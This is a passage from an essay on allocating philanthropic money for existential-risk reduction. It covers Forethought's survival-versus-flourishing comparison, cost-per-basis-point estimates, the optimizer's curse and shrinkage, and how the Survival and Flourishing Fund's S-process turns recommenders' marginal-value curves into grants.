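(Forethought's own table prints both gains behind the 9,801 a hundred times too large, but the ratio is right.)

A third measure gives a ratio of 1 in every row. Value is the product of *S* and *F*, so raising either by 1% of its current level adds 1% to the total. Someone who believes the figures in the last row could truthfully say that the scale of flourishing is equal to that of survival, 99 times as large, or 9,801 times as large, depending on the measure.

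The choice of measure does not change which grant does more good, provided that the funder measures tractability in the same units. Suppose a grant could add 0.1 percentage points to either *S* or *F*, starting from 80% and 10%. Measured in points, it makes equal progress on both, so it does 8 times as much good when spent on flourishing. Measured as a share of the shortfall, it removes 0.5% of the survival problem but only 0.11% of the flourishing problem. Flourishing is then 4.5 times less tractable, and dividing its 36-fold advantage in scale by 4.5 gives 8 again. On the third measure, the grant raises *S* by 0.125% of its level and *F* by 1%, which is also a ratio of 8.

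A funder who mixed the measures by combining the 9,801 in the last row with a tractability estimate in points would overrate flourishing work 99-fold. Using scale alone isn't safe either, because the size of the ratio depends on the unit of progress the funder chooses.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also relies too heavily on scale. It argues that if the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of the best one, so flourishing would probably matter more than survival even if it were extremely intractable. But then a grant that doubled one of the factors would add only another 10⁻²⁰ to *F*. This would double the expected value of the future, the same gain as from doubling the chance of survival.

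Both of Forethought's ratios fall below 1 when *S* is lower than *F*, and MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. Seth Herd, another commenter on MacAskill's post, argued that people who have studied AI alignment longest tend to put the risk far above 10%. Even at a 50% risk, the ratios are 5 and 9 if *F* is 10%. The low value of *F* matters more, and it depends on a demanding view of what the future could be. People who think a peaceful, happy, free society on Earth would be 90% as good as possible should put *F* much higher if they expect us to get one. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 90%, survival has the greater scale on both measures.

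### Which worlds a survival grant saves

Forethought also argues that these figures overstate the value of survival work, because a world at high risk of catastrophe would probably flourish less if it survived. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. The average *F* is still 10%, and the average risk is still 20%.

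Suppose a funder learns that a grant prevented a catastrophe. Catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that the grant saved that world. The funder should expect *F* to be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, instead of 10%. A point of *S* is therefore worth about a fifth of what it seemed, and the ratio rises from 8 to about 42.

The size of the correction depends on assuming that the grant prevents the same *share* of catastrophes in both worlds. If it instead lowers the risk by one percentage point in each, the worlds it saves are evenly split and *F* goes back to 10%. A grant that works only when a competent government acts on its results would mostly save well-run worlds, which would raise *F*. Research grants probably include all three kinds, so a fivefold discount isn't justified for survival work in general.

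Commenters on MacAskill's post also doubted that dangerous worlds are bad worlds. Larks argued that competition drives AI risk but has also been one of the most positive forces in human development, so a world under a single power might be safer but flourish less. Ben West said that much of the risk depends on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is, that seem to have little to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill answered that if your work made the difference, the problem was solvable and nobody else had solved it, which suggests a "pretty messed up world". Forethought itself gives an argument for the commenters' view. If the same hardware can do far more than we now know how to make it do, AI takeover is more likely, but the best use of that hardware would also be more valuable.

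### Multiplying the three factors

Allowing for uncertainty about *S* and *F*, Forethought puts the scale of the flourishing problem at about 100 times that of survival. It guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel.

If the differences in neglectedness and tractability cancel, a dollar spent on flourishing does about 100 times as much good as one spent on survival. Flourishing is still ahead by a factor of 10 under the least favorable combination, in which it is 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable. Forethought concludes only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark" as survival. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill gives tractability as the reason he isn't confident that flourishing ranks higher. Forethought's conclusion seems to include an extra discount that isn't in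 any of the three estimates, presumably because he and Trammell don't fully trust their figure for tractability.

The argument that work on flourishing is neglected rests partly on what people would pay for. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Some of that money should arrive as the danger becomes clearer. But few people would pay anything to ensure that distant galaxies are put to their best use. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, counts only about ten people working specifically on securing a near-best long-term future.

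Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned in a comment on MacAskill's post whether fear of death produces this kind of spending. He noted that aging has killed nearly everyone who didn't die of something else first, yet people spend more on their local sports teams than on anti-aging research. If he is right, survival could stay neglected for much longer than Forethought expects.

MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that the same argument about demand counts against the tractability of work on flourishing. Telling people about a danger they already want to avoid may be much easier than getting them to care about something new. Some would resist, for instance if giving AI systems rights went against their interests. A foundation can also stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research without anyone's agreement, while rules for space or AI rights usually need governments, often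 several at once.

David Manheim had already made a broader objection in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025). He argued that we know the likely sources of existential risk and have some idea how to reduce them, but have very little evidence about what guides a civilization over centuries. He also argued that most attempts to guide one might help in some futures and do harm in others. AI rights, for example, could protect digital minds from abuse but also leave humans hopelessly outnumbered and powerless, as Ben West observed.

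Derek Shiller replied to Manheim that technology, and AI in particular, may make it possible to design institutions that keep promoting the same goals for very long periods. Tyler John went further, arguing that if we can build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, we can predictably shape the whole future. Manheim answered that building such agents *is* the alignment problem, which most people would count as survival work. Shiller and John explain how an effect could last, but a funder also needs to know whether a particular grant would push in a good direction.

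### Can early funding make a field tractable?

MacAskill and Trammell's main reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. Early on, a donor worried about AI takeover could fund almost nobody except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MacAskill and Trammell were very skeptical that the field could make progress. There are now dozens of organizations to join or support. Forethought credits this growth to strategic research, the founding of groups that could absorb money and talent, and advances in machine learning that made it clearer what might work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said the impact of that early work was one reason for his current focus.

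This fits GiveWell's observation that a funder may find good projects only after committing to a cause. The first people paid to work out which questions are answerable may later start organizations and train others. The first grants might therefore be very valuable even if they solve almost none of the problem, because they raise the value of later grants. For flourishing, Forethought recommends starting with "baby" versions of the big questions. For example, researchers could study which values to give today's AI models before anyone has to choose them for a superintelligence, and rules for asteroid mining could set precedents for dividing resources beyond the solar system.

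The history supports this only weakly. Machine learning would have advanced without any safety grants, and that progress may account for much of the change. Counting organizations shows that a field can absorb money, but doesn't measure progress on the problem. Forethought also doesn't compare AI safety with fields that received early money and made no progress, so we can't tell how often the method works. AI safety took many years to develop, and MacAskill and Trammell, writing in August 2025, accept that work on flourishing may not produce results before superintelligence arrives. They say that this work looks comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

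A better argument for a first grant is that nobody knows how tractable flourishing work is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is as tractable as survival work and a 90% chance that it achieves nothing. Its expected tractability is then one tenth that of survival work, which is at the top of Forethought's range. Spending a few million dollars might show which is true before anyone commits $100 million, and would be worthwhile even if the answer were usually disappointing.

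### A tenfold error and $100 million

Suppose other funders spend $300 million a year on survival and $10 million on flourishing, so that flourishing is 30 times more neglected, and suppose it is also 30 times less tractable. Both factors of 30 are well inside Forethought's ranges. If returns are logarithmic, a funder with $100 million should divide it so that the ratio of total spending on the two problems is as close as possible to the ratio of their scale × tractability, as in the three-area example. The table shows how much of the $100 million goes to flourishing if the tractability estimate is right, ten times too high, or ten times too low.

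| Scale of flourishing relative to survival | 300 times less tractable | 30 times less tractable | 3 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (S = 65%, F = 50%) | $0 | $14M | $100M |
| 36 (S = 80%, F = 10%) | $34M | $100M | $100M |
| 100 (Forethought's estimate) | $93M | $100M | $100M |

With Forethought's estimate of scale, a tenfold error in tractability hardly changes the portfolio, because flourishing starts with so little money. Flourishing would have to be about 3,000 times less tractable before its share fell to $3 million. With the lowest scale ratio, a tenfold error can move the entire budget between surviving and flourishing. A funder who considered only scale would give flourishing the whole budget in all nine cases, while one who considered only tractability would give it nothing.

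A real funder is likely to see much smaller differences than these. If about ten people work directly on the problem, $100 million is $10 million per person, and the logarithmic curve assumes there are projects to spend it on. Forethought advises many individuals to build up skills or savings until the field has more opportunities. A foundation could do much the same by making a few exploratory grants and saving the rest or spending it on survival.

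Many grants also serve both surviving and flourishing. jackva argues in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably help one goal and not the other, so settling the question would have little practical use. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Cotton-Barratt said that much existing work affects both, and that he thinks of AI risk as almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. On that definition, most alignment research counts as work on flourishing, which then looks less neglected even though funding hasn't changed.

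Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the Forethought essays with MacAskill, hopes that aiming for a great future and improving an ordinary one will call for similar actions. His example in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* is preventing a small group from seizing power, which looks good for either aim. A funder could support research on AI-enabled coups without settling the values of *S* and *F*. The comparison matters more for grants on deep-space governance, which would do little for survival this century and whose value would depend almost entirely on *F*.

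## Estimates of what it costs to reduce existential risk

Forethought compared whole problems, but a funder deciding on a grant needs to know what that grant would achieve. One unit for measuring this is the basis point of existential risk, a hundredth of a percentage point of the probability of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point. If every basis point is worth the same (Forethought's *S* × *F* model gives reasons to doubt this), a funder can compare pathogen tests with control research by the cost of removing one basis point, without putting a value on the future.

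In 2021, Linch, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how much people would pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. The answer could rule out entire causes. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or 0.01 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating that risk would be worth only $1 million. The size of a risk therefore still matters, because it limits what any work on that risk can achieve.

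Linch proposed that funders back projects with solid estimates of around $100 million per basis point, and mostly limit themselves to research and seed grants when the estimate is around $1 billion. Linch worked backward to these figures from one undisclosed project that people had recently come to think worth funding. A friend of Linch's divided all the available money by all the remaining risk and got slightly lower figures.

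### Top-down and bottom-up

The friend's method is top-down. Suppose funders have already spent $1 billion on reducing existential risk and have $10 billion left, and the remaining risk is 20%, or 2,000 basis points. If the $10 billion eliminated that risk, the average cost would be $5 million per basis point.

A funder deciding which grants to make needs to know the marginal cost, though. If returns are logarithmic, the next basis point of risk reduction costs about $1.2 million and the last one about $13 million. A project that costs $10 million per basis point is therefore less cost-effective than average but still worth funding.

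Assuming that $10 billion would remove all the risk is very generous. If it removed only a tenth, every price would rise tenfold, and the last basis point would cost about $132 million. The top-down estimate depends on a guess about tractability as well as on a budget and a level of risk. That guess is easy to miss when the estimate assumes the money removes all the risk.

A bottom-up estimate starts from one project. Suppose a team wants $20 million to develop a way of controlling untrusted AI systems and has a 20% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, there is a 10% chance that a leading company adopts the method and wouldn't otherwise have used something as good. Assume the risk of AI takeover is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, and adoption would remove 1% of that risk. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.2 basis points, so the project costs $100 million per basis point.

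The first three numbers are guesses. If all three are too high or all three are too low by a factor of three, the true cost could be as low as $3.7 million or as high as $2.7 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel, but an enthusiast is likely to be too optimistic at every step.

At $100 million, this grant is far too expensive if the last basis point costs $13 million, but reasonable if it costs $132 million. The top-down figure is at least useful for catching absurd bottom-up ones. If fifty programs costing $200 million each were each estimated to remove one percentage point of risk, together they would spend the $10 billion and remove 50 percentage points, which is impossible if the total risk is 20 points.

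### A range of several thousandfold

The highest cost estimate in common use comes from Open Philanthropy. In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved. Saving the world means removing 10,000 basis points of existential risk, so each basis point costs $20 billion, and $1 billion removes 0.05 basis points. Her estimate was for research that would speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could absorb a huge amount of money and still beat its global health grants, so it chose a robust intervention and estimated its effect conservatively. Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

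A model of reforming powerful institutions, such as the US president's executive office, estimates a reduction of 100 basis points per $1 billion, or $10 million per basis point. That is 2,000 times cheaper than Open Philanthropy's figure. Its builders wanted to find which institutions deserved the most attention, and they warned readers not to trust the absolute numbers. One reader was unsure whether the model assumed a single payment of $100 million per institution or $100 million every year for a century, in which case $1 billion would buy only about one basis point. The builders confirmed that they meant the single payment.

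Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, collected these and other estimates and added three of his own. The lowest of the three, a top-down estimate, assumes that $3 billion to $15 billion would eliminate a risk of 7% to 30%, at a mean cost of $5.4 million per basis point. The highest assumes that a "mega Manhattan project" employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years would reduce the risk from 100% to zero, at a cost of roughly $3 billion per basis point.

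His third model falls between the two routes. It starts from a guess that the whole AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divides the cost of employing that community by the reduction. This gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The median is $27 million but the mean is $94 billion, because in a few of the simulations the community achieves almost nothing. Averaging basis points per dollar instead, which is what matters to a funder who wants the largest expected reduction, gives about $7 million per basis point. The model also leaves out the possibility, which Sempere takes seriously, that the community has increased the risk, for example by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

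| Estimate | Price per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the money removes all the risk | $5.4M | 185 | Spotting excellent grants |
| Institutional reform | $10M | 100 | Ranking institutions |
| AI safety community (median) | $27M | 37 | A benchmark for other projects |
| Linch's answer | $100M to $1B | 1 to 10 | A bar for grants |
| Rethink Priorities' default settings | $133M to $333M | 3 to 7.5 | Illustrating a comparison with global health |
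| Mega Manhattan project | $3B | 0.3 | Rejecting hopeless grants |
| Open Philanthropy | $20B | 0.05 | Testing how much money the field could absorb |

(The Rethink Priorities model, by a research group that compares causes, has $8 billion to $20 billion reducing risk by 0.6%, which is 60 basis points. Sempere lists the price as $1.6 million to $4 million, apparently through a slip in the division.)

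Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions, and recent work hasn't narrowed it. Sempere published his thresholds in July 2026 but wrote them some years earlier, using a 2022 count of people working in AI safety.

A newer paper by the economist Charles Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from what reducing the risk is worth. The government usually values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic risk could be justified, and he told Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability would justify economically large action. For 340 million Americans, $100,000 each comes to $34 trillion per percentage point, or $340 billion per basis point, which is more than 60,000 times Sempere's lowest price.

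Both numbers could be right, because one is what a basis point is worth and the other is what it might cost. Sempere compares this to headphones. He once worked out that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would be foolish to pay that much when he can buy an excellent pair for under $500. A government deciding whether to spend more on AI safety than on roads needs to know what a basis point is worth, while a foundation that has already set aside $100 million for AI safety needs to know what one costs. The foundation would waste most of its money if it accepted every project priced below what a basis point is worth.

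The size of an outcome and the marginal tractability of research on it are easy to confuse. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum summary of Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), reports that the United States should spend 1% to 8% of GDP a year. A commenter noticed that the summary left out how much each dollar would reduce the risk, which the argument has to assume.

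### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder makes unbiased cost estimates for 30 projects and funds the one that looks cheapest. That project will probably cost more than estimated, because some estimates are too low by chance, and a project is more likely to look cheapest if its estimate is one of those. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options and on how much their true values differ. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options it is too high by about 2. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their earlier simulation, showed that the effect shrinks slowly as the options get further apart. With gaps of one standard error, someone choosing among three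 options picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates it by 0.54.

Estimated prices per basis point are often wrong by a multiplicative factor, which makes the curse more severe. If the typical error is a factor of three, the best-looking of 30 equally good projects tends to look about nine times as good as it is.

A disappointed funder may still have chosen correctly, since the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, just expecting too much from them, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally noisy and come from the same kind of project, correcting for the noise moves them closer to the average without changing their order. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others, and a commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries that this applies to AI safety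 research, whose value is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving people cash.

The correction is called *shrinkage*. It combines the estimate *V* with the average *m* of similar projects:

corrected estimate = *α* × *V* + (1 − *α*) × *m*, where *α* = *σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *s*²)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the true values across similar projects, and *s* is the standard error of the estimate. An estimate with no error gets full weight (*α* = 1), and one with a very large error gets almost none.

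Suppose projects remove an average of 5 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion, with a standard deviation of 5. A testing project has an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 2.5, and a control project has an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 10.

| | Estimate | Standard error | *α* | Corrected estimate | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing project | 12 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.6 | $83M | $94M |
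| Control project | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | $50M | $125M |

The control project looked much better and is now worse. It would have needed an estimate above 33 to stay ahead.

This reversal depends on both projects coming from the same population. If the true values of control projects vary more, with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, then *α* rises to 0.8 and the corrected estimate to 17, so control ranks first again. Noise alone is therefore no reason to prefer the safer project, because the funder has to compare it with how much the true values vary. Nobody has a record of true values for existential risk projects.

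### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky had used the same formula to argue against the practice of multiplying a chain of rough guesses and giving to whatever comes out highest. Donors who do this should, by their own logic, prefer a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

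His most striking result is about extravagant claims. Suppose past experience suggests that actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action has value *X*, but the claim is so rough that its standard error is also *X*. The weight on the claim is 1 ÷ (1 + *X*²), so the corrected value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 is worth about 0.01. Past a certain point, claiming more makes the action *less* attractive. (Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics behind the formula for GiveWell.)

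Cutting a shaky estimate by a fixed 90% or 99%, as many donors would do and consider cautious, doesn't help because a large enough *X* overwhelms the discount. Karnofsky didn't want donors to apply his formula mechanically either, since they rarely know the right average or spread. He preferred to rely on informed judgment and on conclusions that several unrelated arguments support.

Ord replied that Karnofsky had conflated two issues. In Ord's view, donors should still maximize expected value, and the mistake was to treat a raw estimate as an expected value. Ord also thought that a normal distribution was the wrong starting point when the stakes are extreme. Under a normal distribution, an action ten standard deviations above average is about 10²² times rarer than an average one, so anyone who starts there has nearly ruled out extraordinary opportunities before looking at any evidence. If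 the best projects are sometimes thousands of times better than typical ones, large claims should still carry some weight after being discounted.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how sensitive the result is to how much charities are assumed to vary in cost-effectiveness. He supposed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity at the edge of the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if most charities fall within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, or for about $4,500 if most fall within a 10,000-fold range.

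Karnofsky later agreed that his adjustment doesn't rule out supporting existential risk charities in general. He thought it ruled out supporting those that rely on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their own impact. This fairly modest conclusion still counts against funding charities based on stakes alone.

### Are the stakes or the tractability noisier?

Critics of AI safety have mostly questioned its tractability. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who doubted that anyone could tell whether an AI risk charity reduces the chance of doom by a minuscule amount or by an unimaginably smaller one. The post argues that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. But even people who expect larger effects disagree widely about their size. Sempere's estimate of existential risk ranges from 7% to 30%, a factor of about four, while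 his estimate of what the AI safety community has achieved spans a factor of 200.

The value of the future is more uncertain than either, but this matters less for ranking projects than it seems. If a funder overestimates that value tenfold, every project that reduces existential risk looks ten times better and the ranking stays the same. Misjudging the overall risk of AI takeover also leaves the ranking unchanged when all the projects address that risk. Only errors that differ between projects can change the ranking. Within AI safety, many of those errors are about tractability, but some are about stakes, such as how much of the total risk comes from stolen model weights.

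The answer can change a portfolio considerably. Suppose area X has three times the stakes of area Y, and Y appears six times as tractable. If returns are logarithmic, a sole funder should split $100 million in proportion to stakes × tractability, or 3 to 6, so X gets $33 million. Suppose the estimates of tractability are so noisy that *α* is 0.5. Because these are ratios, the correction applies to their logarithms, and Y's sixfold advantage shrinks to √6, or about 2.4. X's share rises to $55 million. If the estimates of stakes are noisy instead, X's threefold advantage shrinks to √3, or about 1.7, and X gets only $22 million.

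If estimates of tractability contain no information, the funder should treat all areas as equally tractable and split the money by stakes, so outcome-level framing is right. Marginal-tractability framing is right in the opposite case, where estimates of stakes contain no information. Tractability is probably the noisier factor within AI safety, so a funder should discount large differences in estimated tractability. This discount favors high-stakes areas somewhat more than the raw estimates do.

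It may be better to reduce the noise in the estimates. Suppose a funder is choosing among 30 projects from the population in the shrinkage example, which averages 5 basis points per $1 billion with a standard deviation of 5. If every estimate has a standard error of 10, the top-ranked project will deliver about 9.6 basis points per $1 billion on average. If better research cuts the standard error to 2.5, it will deliver about 14.1. A funder with $100 million could spend up to about $32 million on that research and still reduce risk by as much as it would have without it, provided that the top-ranked project can use all the remaining money. Few funders would spend that much, but an hour or two of research per grant is probably too little.

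### Sempere's alternatives

Sempere doubts that most funders should try to estimate basis points directly. Nobody can observe what would have happened both with and without a grant, and an estimate built on a long chain of guesses may not convince even the person who made it. He recommends measuring *intermediate outputs*, such as policy engagement, mentoring or quality-adjusted research papers, and using them as proxies for risk reduction.

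Sempere suggests evaluating a fellowship that trains researchers by comparing the applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Suppose that two years later 30% of the first group work in AI safety and 20% of the second do. If a place costs $50,000, the program adds one researcher for every $500,000. Converting that into basis points of existential risk would require a guess about what a researcher achieves. But a funder can rank two fellowships that produce similar researchers without making that guess, because it would be the same for both. Comparing a fellowship with a policy institute is harder, because the funder must decide how many researchers are worth one good law.

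*Relative values* are one way to make that exchange. Several people estimate how many times as valuable one project is as another, and the funder uses their answers to place all the projects on a single scale. Unlike the 1-to-5 ratings that O'Brien and colleagues multiplied, these answers are ratios, so a project that scores twice as high is meant to be twice as valuable. But the method takes a lot of time, and it records people's intuitions without showing whether those intuitions are right.

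The other method Sempere recommends outright is to set *decision thresholds*, since a funder only has to decide whether to make a grant. A project that costs less than about $5.4 million per basis point deserves enthusiastic funding, and one that costs more than about $3 billion should get nothing. A project between the two should be compared with ordinary technical safety research, for which Sempere uses MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, as the benchmark. The control project, at $100 million per basis point, is more expensive than his median estimate of $27 million for MATS, but well inside his range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The thresholds would help the funder avoid some terrible grants, but the decision on this one would still require judgment.

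## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates dollar by dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people how much good the next dollar would do at each organization, and software turns their answers into grants. The fund can therefore compare grants without estimating basis points. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. From 2019 to 2025 it organized about $152 million in gifts and grants, according to a copy of its homepage kept by Longterm Wiki. Most of the money now goes to AI, which received 86% of the 2025 round, compared with 7% for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025). The fund's method is close to pure marginal-tractability framing, though the size of outcomes still affects the results in a few ways.

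### From applications to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-process, for "simulation process", because the people involved can simulate many ways of delegating the money before they settle on one. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The funders agree on a group of *recommenders* to read the applications. The fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* gives the usual number as four to twelve.
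2. Each recommender draws a *marginal value curve* for each organization they evaluate. The curve needs three choices: how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars would be useful at all, and how the value declines in between.
3. The software gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it takes a small sum ($1,000 in the 2021 round) and puts it wherever that recommender's curves now show the highest value.
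4. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, argue about them in meetings and revise their curves. They can vote for as many topics as they like.
5. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders. A funder might want the first $2 million to follow one person's advice and then divide further money between two people.

Funders can adjust the final amounts or ignore the recommendations. In 2021 the recommenders could also draw a curve for holding money until a later round, which gave each of them a personal funding bar.

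### Two organizations and $2 million

Suppose a single recommender has $2 million to divide between two organizations. Organization A's first dollar does 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly, reaching zero at $1 million. Organization B's first dollar does 6 units, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to zero at $3 million. If *a* and *b* are the grants in millions of dollars, A's next dollar is worth 10 − 10*a* and B's is worth 6 − 2*b*.

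The first $400,000 all goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. After that, the software sends B $5 for every $1 it sends A, since the value of A's next dollar falls five times as fast as B's. The money is all spent when 10 − 10*a* = 6 − 2*b* and *a* + *b* = 2, where *a* and *b* are the amounts given to A and B in millions of dollars. A gets about $0.67 million and B about $1.33 million, and the next dollar would do 3.3 units of good at either.

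| Rule | A gets | B gets | Total good (millions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalize marginal value | $0.67M | $1.33M | 10.7 |
| Fill A first | $1M | $1M | 10 |
| Fill B first | $0 | $2M | 8 |

A funder might fill A first because its first dollar does the most good. But A's last few dollars then do almost nothing, while B's next dollar would do 4 units. A funder focused on the size of outcomes might fill B first, since B could do 9 million units of good with full funding and A only 5 million. The best split could do as much good as the A-first approach for about $1.81 million, so filling A first wastes about a tenth of the budget. It could match the B-first approach for about $1.32 million, so filling B first wastes about a third.

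### A second recommender

Suppose two recommenders direct $1 million each. One has the curves above. The other agrees about B but thinks A is worthless, so puts the whole $1 million into B. As B receives more money, the first recommender has less reason to fund it, and gives B $333,000 and A $667,000, the same amount A got when its supporter controlled all the money.

If the two had averaged their curves, A's first dollar would have been worth 5 and A would have received about $429,000. If they had funded only what both supported, A would have received nothing.

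The fund deliberately designed the process to favor "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it warns that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. This makes sense if the enthusiast knows something the others don't, which seems likely for a strange project in a specialized field, but less sense if the recommenders differ mainly by chance. When 12 people judge the same organization with independent errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.6 standard errors on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the process picks the most optimistic judge as well as the most promising project. Discussion should help, because an enthusiast has to defend the high estimate to people who don't share it.

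### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

In 2024 and 2025, the fund ran two specialized tracks alongside its Main Track. The Freedom Track supported work on preventing concentrations of power and using AI to strengthen freedom, and the Fairness Track supported using AI to empower disadvantaged people. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) break down the money by who recommended it.

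| Recommended by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $11.78M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $3.29M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2.26M | $1.80M |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $1.69M | $3.58M |
| Total | $19.01M | $34.33M |

The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each in 2025. If all 12 recommenders had directed equal sums, each of those tracks would have directed about $7.7 million. The Freedom Track directed $6.3 million more than that, and almost all of the extra money came out of the Fairness Track's equal share. Either Tallinn deferred less to the Fairness recommenders, or they found less that they wanted to fund.

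The track names are a poor guide to what the money funded. Recommenders often funded applications outside their own track, and applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million.

The *synthetic mean recommender* is a simulated extra member whose curves average those of the other members. It directed about a tenth of the money each year, so it only slightly offsets the extra weight the process gives enthusiasts. But it can greatly affect a single grant. FAR AI, an AI safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 in 2025 from the synthetic mean, which suggests broad but moderate support. PIBBSS, a program that studies intelligent behavior in natural and artificial systems, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the synthetic mean.

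Of the 88 projects on the 2025 list, 33 received money from only one of the three tracks. The other recommenders did not necessarily dislike these projects, since they have little reason to add money once one recommender has given a project most of what it can use.

A project can get a grant even if some recommenders dislike it. The fund puts an asterisk beside a project for each recommender who wants to publicly disown the grant. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had two asterisks in 2025 and was still recommended for $667,000.

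The curves are also useful after the budget runs out. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund simulated how it would divide more money. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get 16% of an extra $5 million but 6% of an extra $15 million. The share for METR, which tests what AI models can do, would rise from 4% to 8%. A donor couldn't learn this from a simple ranking, because the best division depends on the total amount.

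### Where the size of outcomes comes in

The software has no separate entry for importance. Importance is first considered in the choice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's goal, "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". Tallinn also publishes his priorities and picks recommenders, so a view about which outcomes matter shapes the round before anyone draws a curve.

After that, the stakes matter only through each recommender's private judgment. Two recommenders might draw the same curve for an organization, both valuing its first dollar at 10, one because it works on the worst possible catastrophe and the other because its plan looks certain to succeed. After his fourth round as a recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that a single marginal value had to reflect "a lot of conflicting considerations". He saw no way to avoid this without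 making the process even more complicated.

The absolute size of the stakes has no effect, because the software compares each recommender's curves only with that person's other curves. Someone who thinks extinction would cost trillions of future lives therefore directs no more money than someone who counts only people alive today. (Averaging is different, because a person who used bigger numbers could dominate the average. In 2025 the fund weighted the curves to give everyone equal influence on the synthetic mean.)

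Differences in stakes *between* organizations matter, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose the recommender in the $2 million example decides A's work is twice as important, which doubles the value of each dollar A receives. Or suppose A convinces the recommender that A could use twice as much money, but its first dollar is still worth 10.

| Change to A's curve | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
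| None | $0.67M | $1.33M |
| Every dollar worth twice as much | $0.82M | $1.18M |
| Twice as many useful dollars | $1.14M | $0.86M |

Doubling the importance of A's cause moves about 8% of the budget to A, and doubling A's room for more funding moves about 24%. A already had two-thirds of the money it could use, so greater importance couldn't add much. With a budget of only $500,000, either change would give A the whole budget. When money is plentiful, an applicant gains more from a convincing plan to spend $2 million than from a convincing argument that its cause is twice as important.

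A matching pledge, which is a promise to pay only if other donors give too, can also raise an applicant's score. In 2025 the software counted the other donors' money as part of a grant's effect, which overstates the effect if they would have given anyway.

### How well people judge safety proposals

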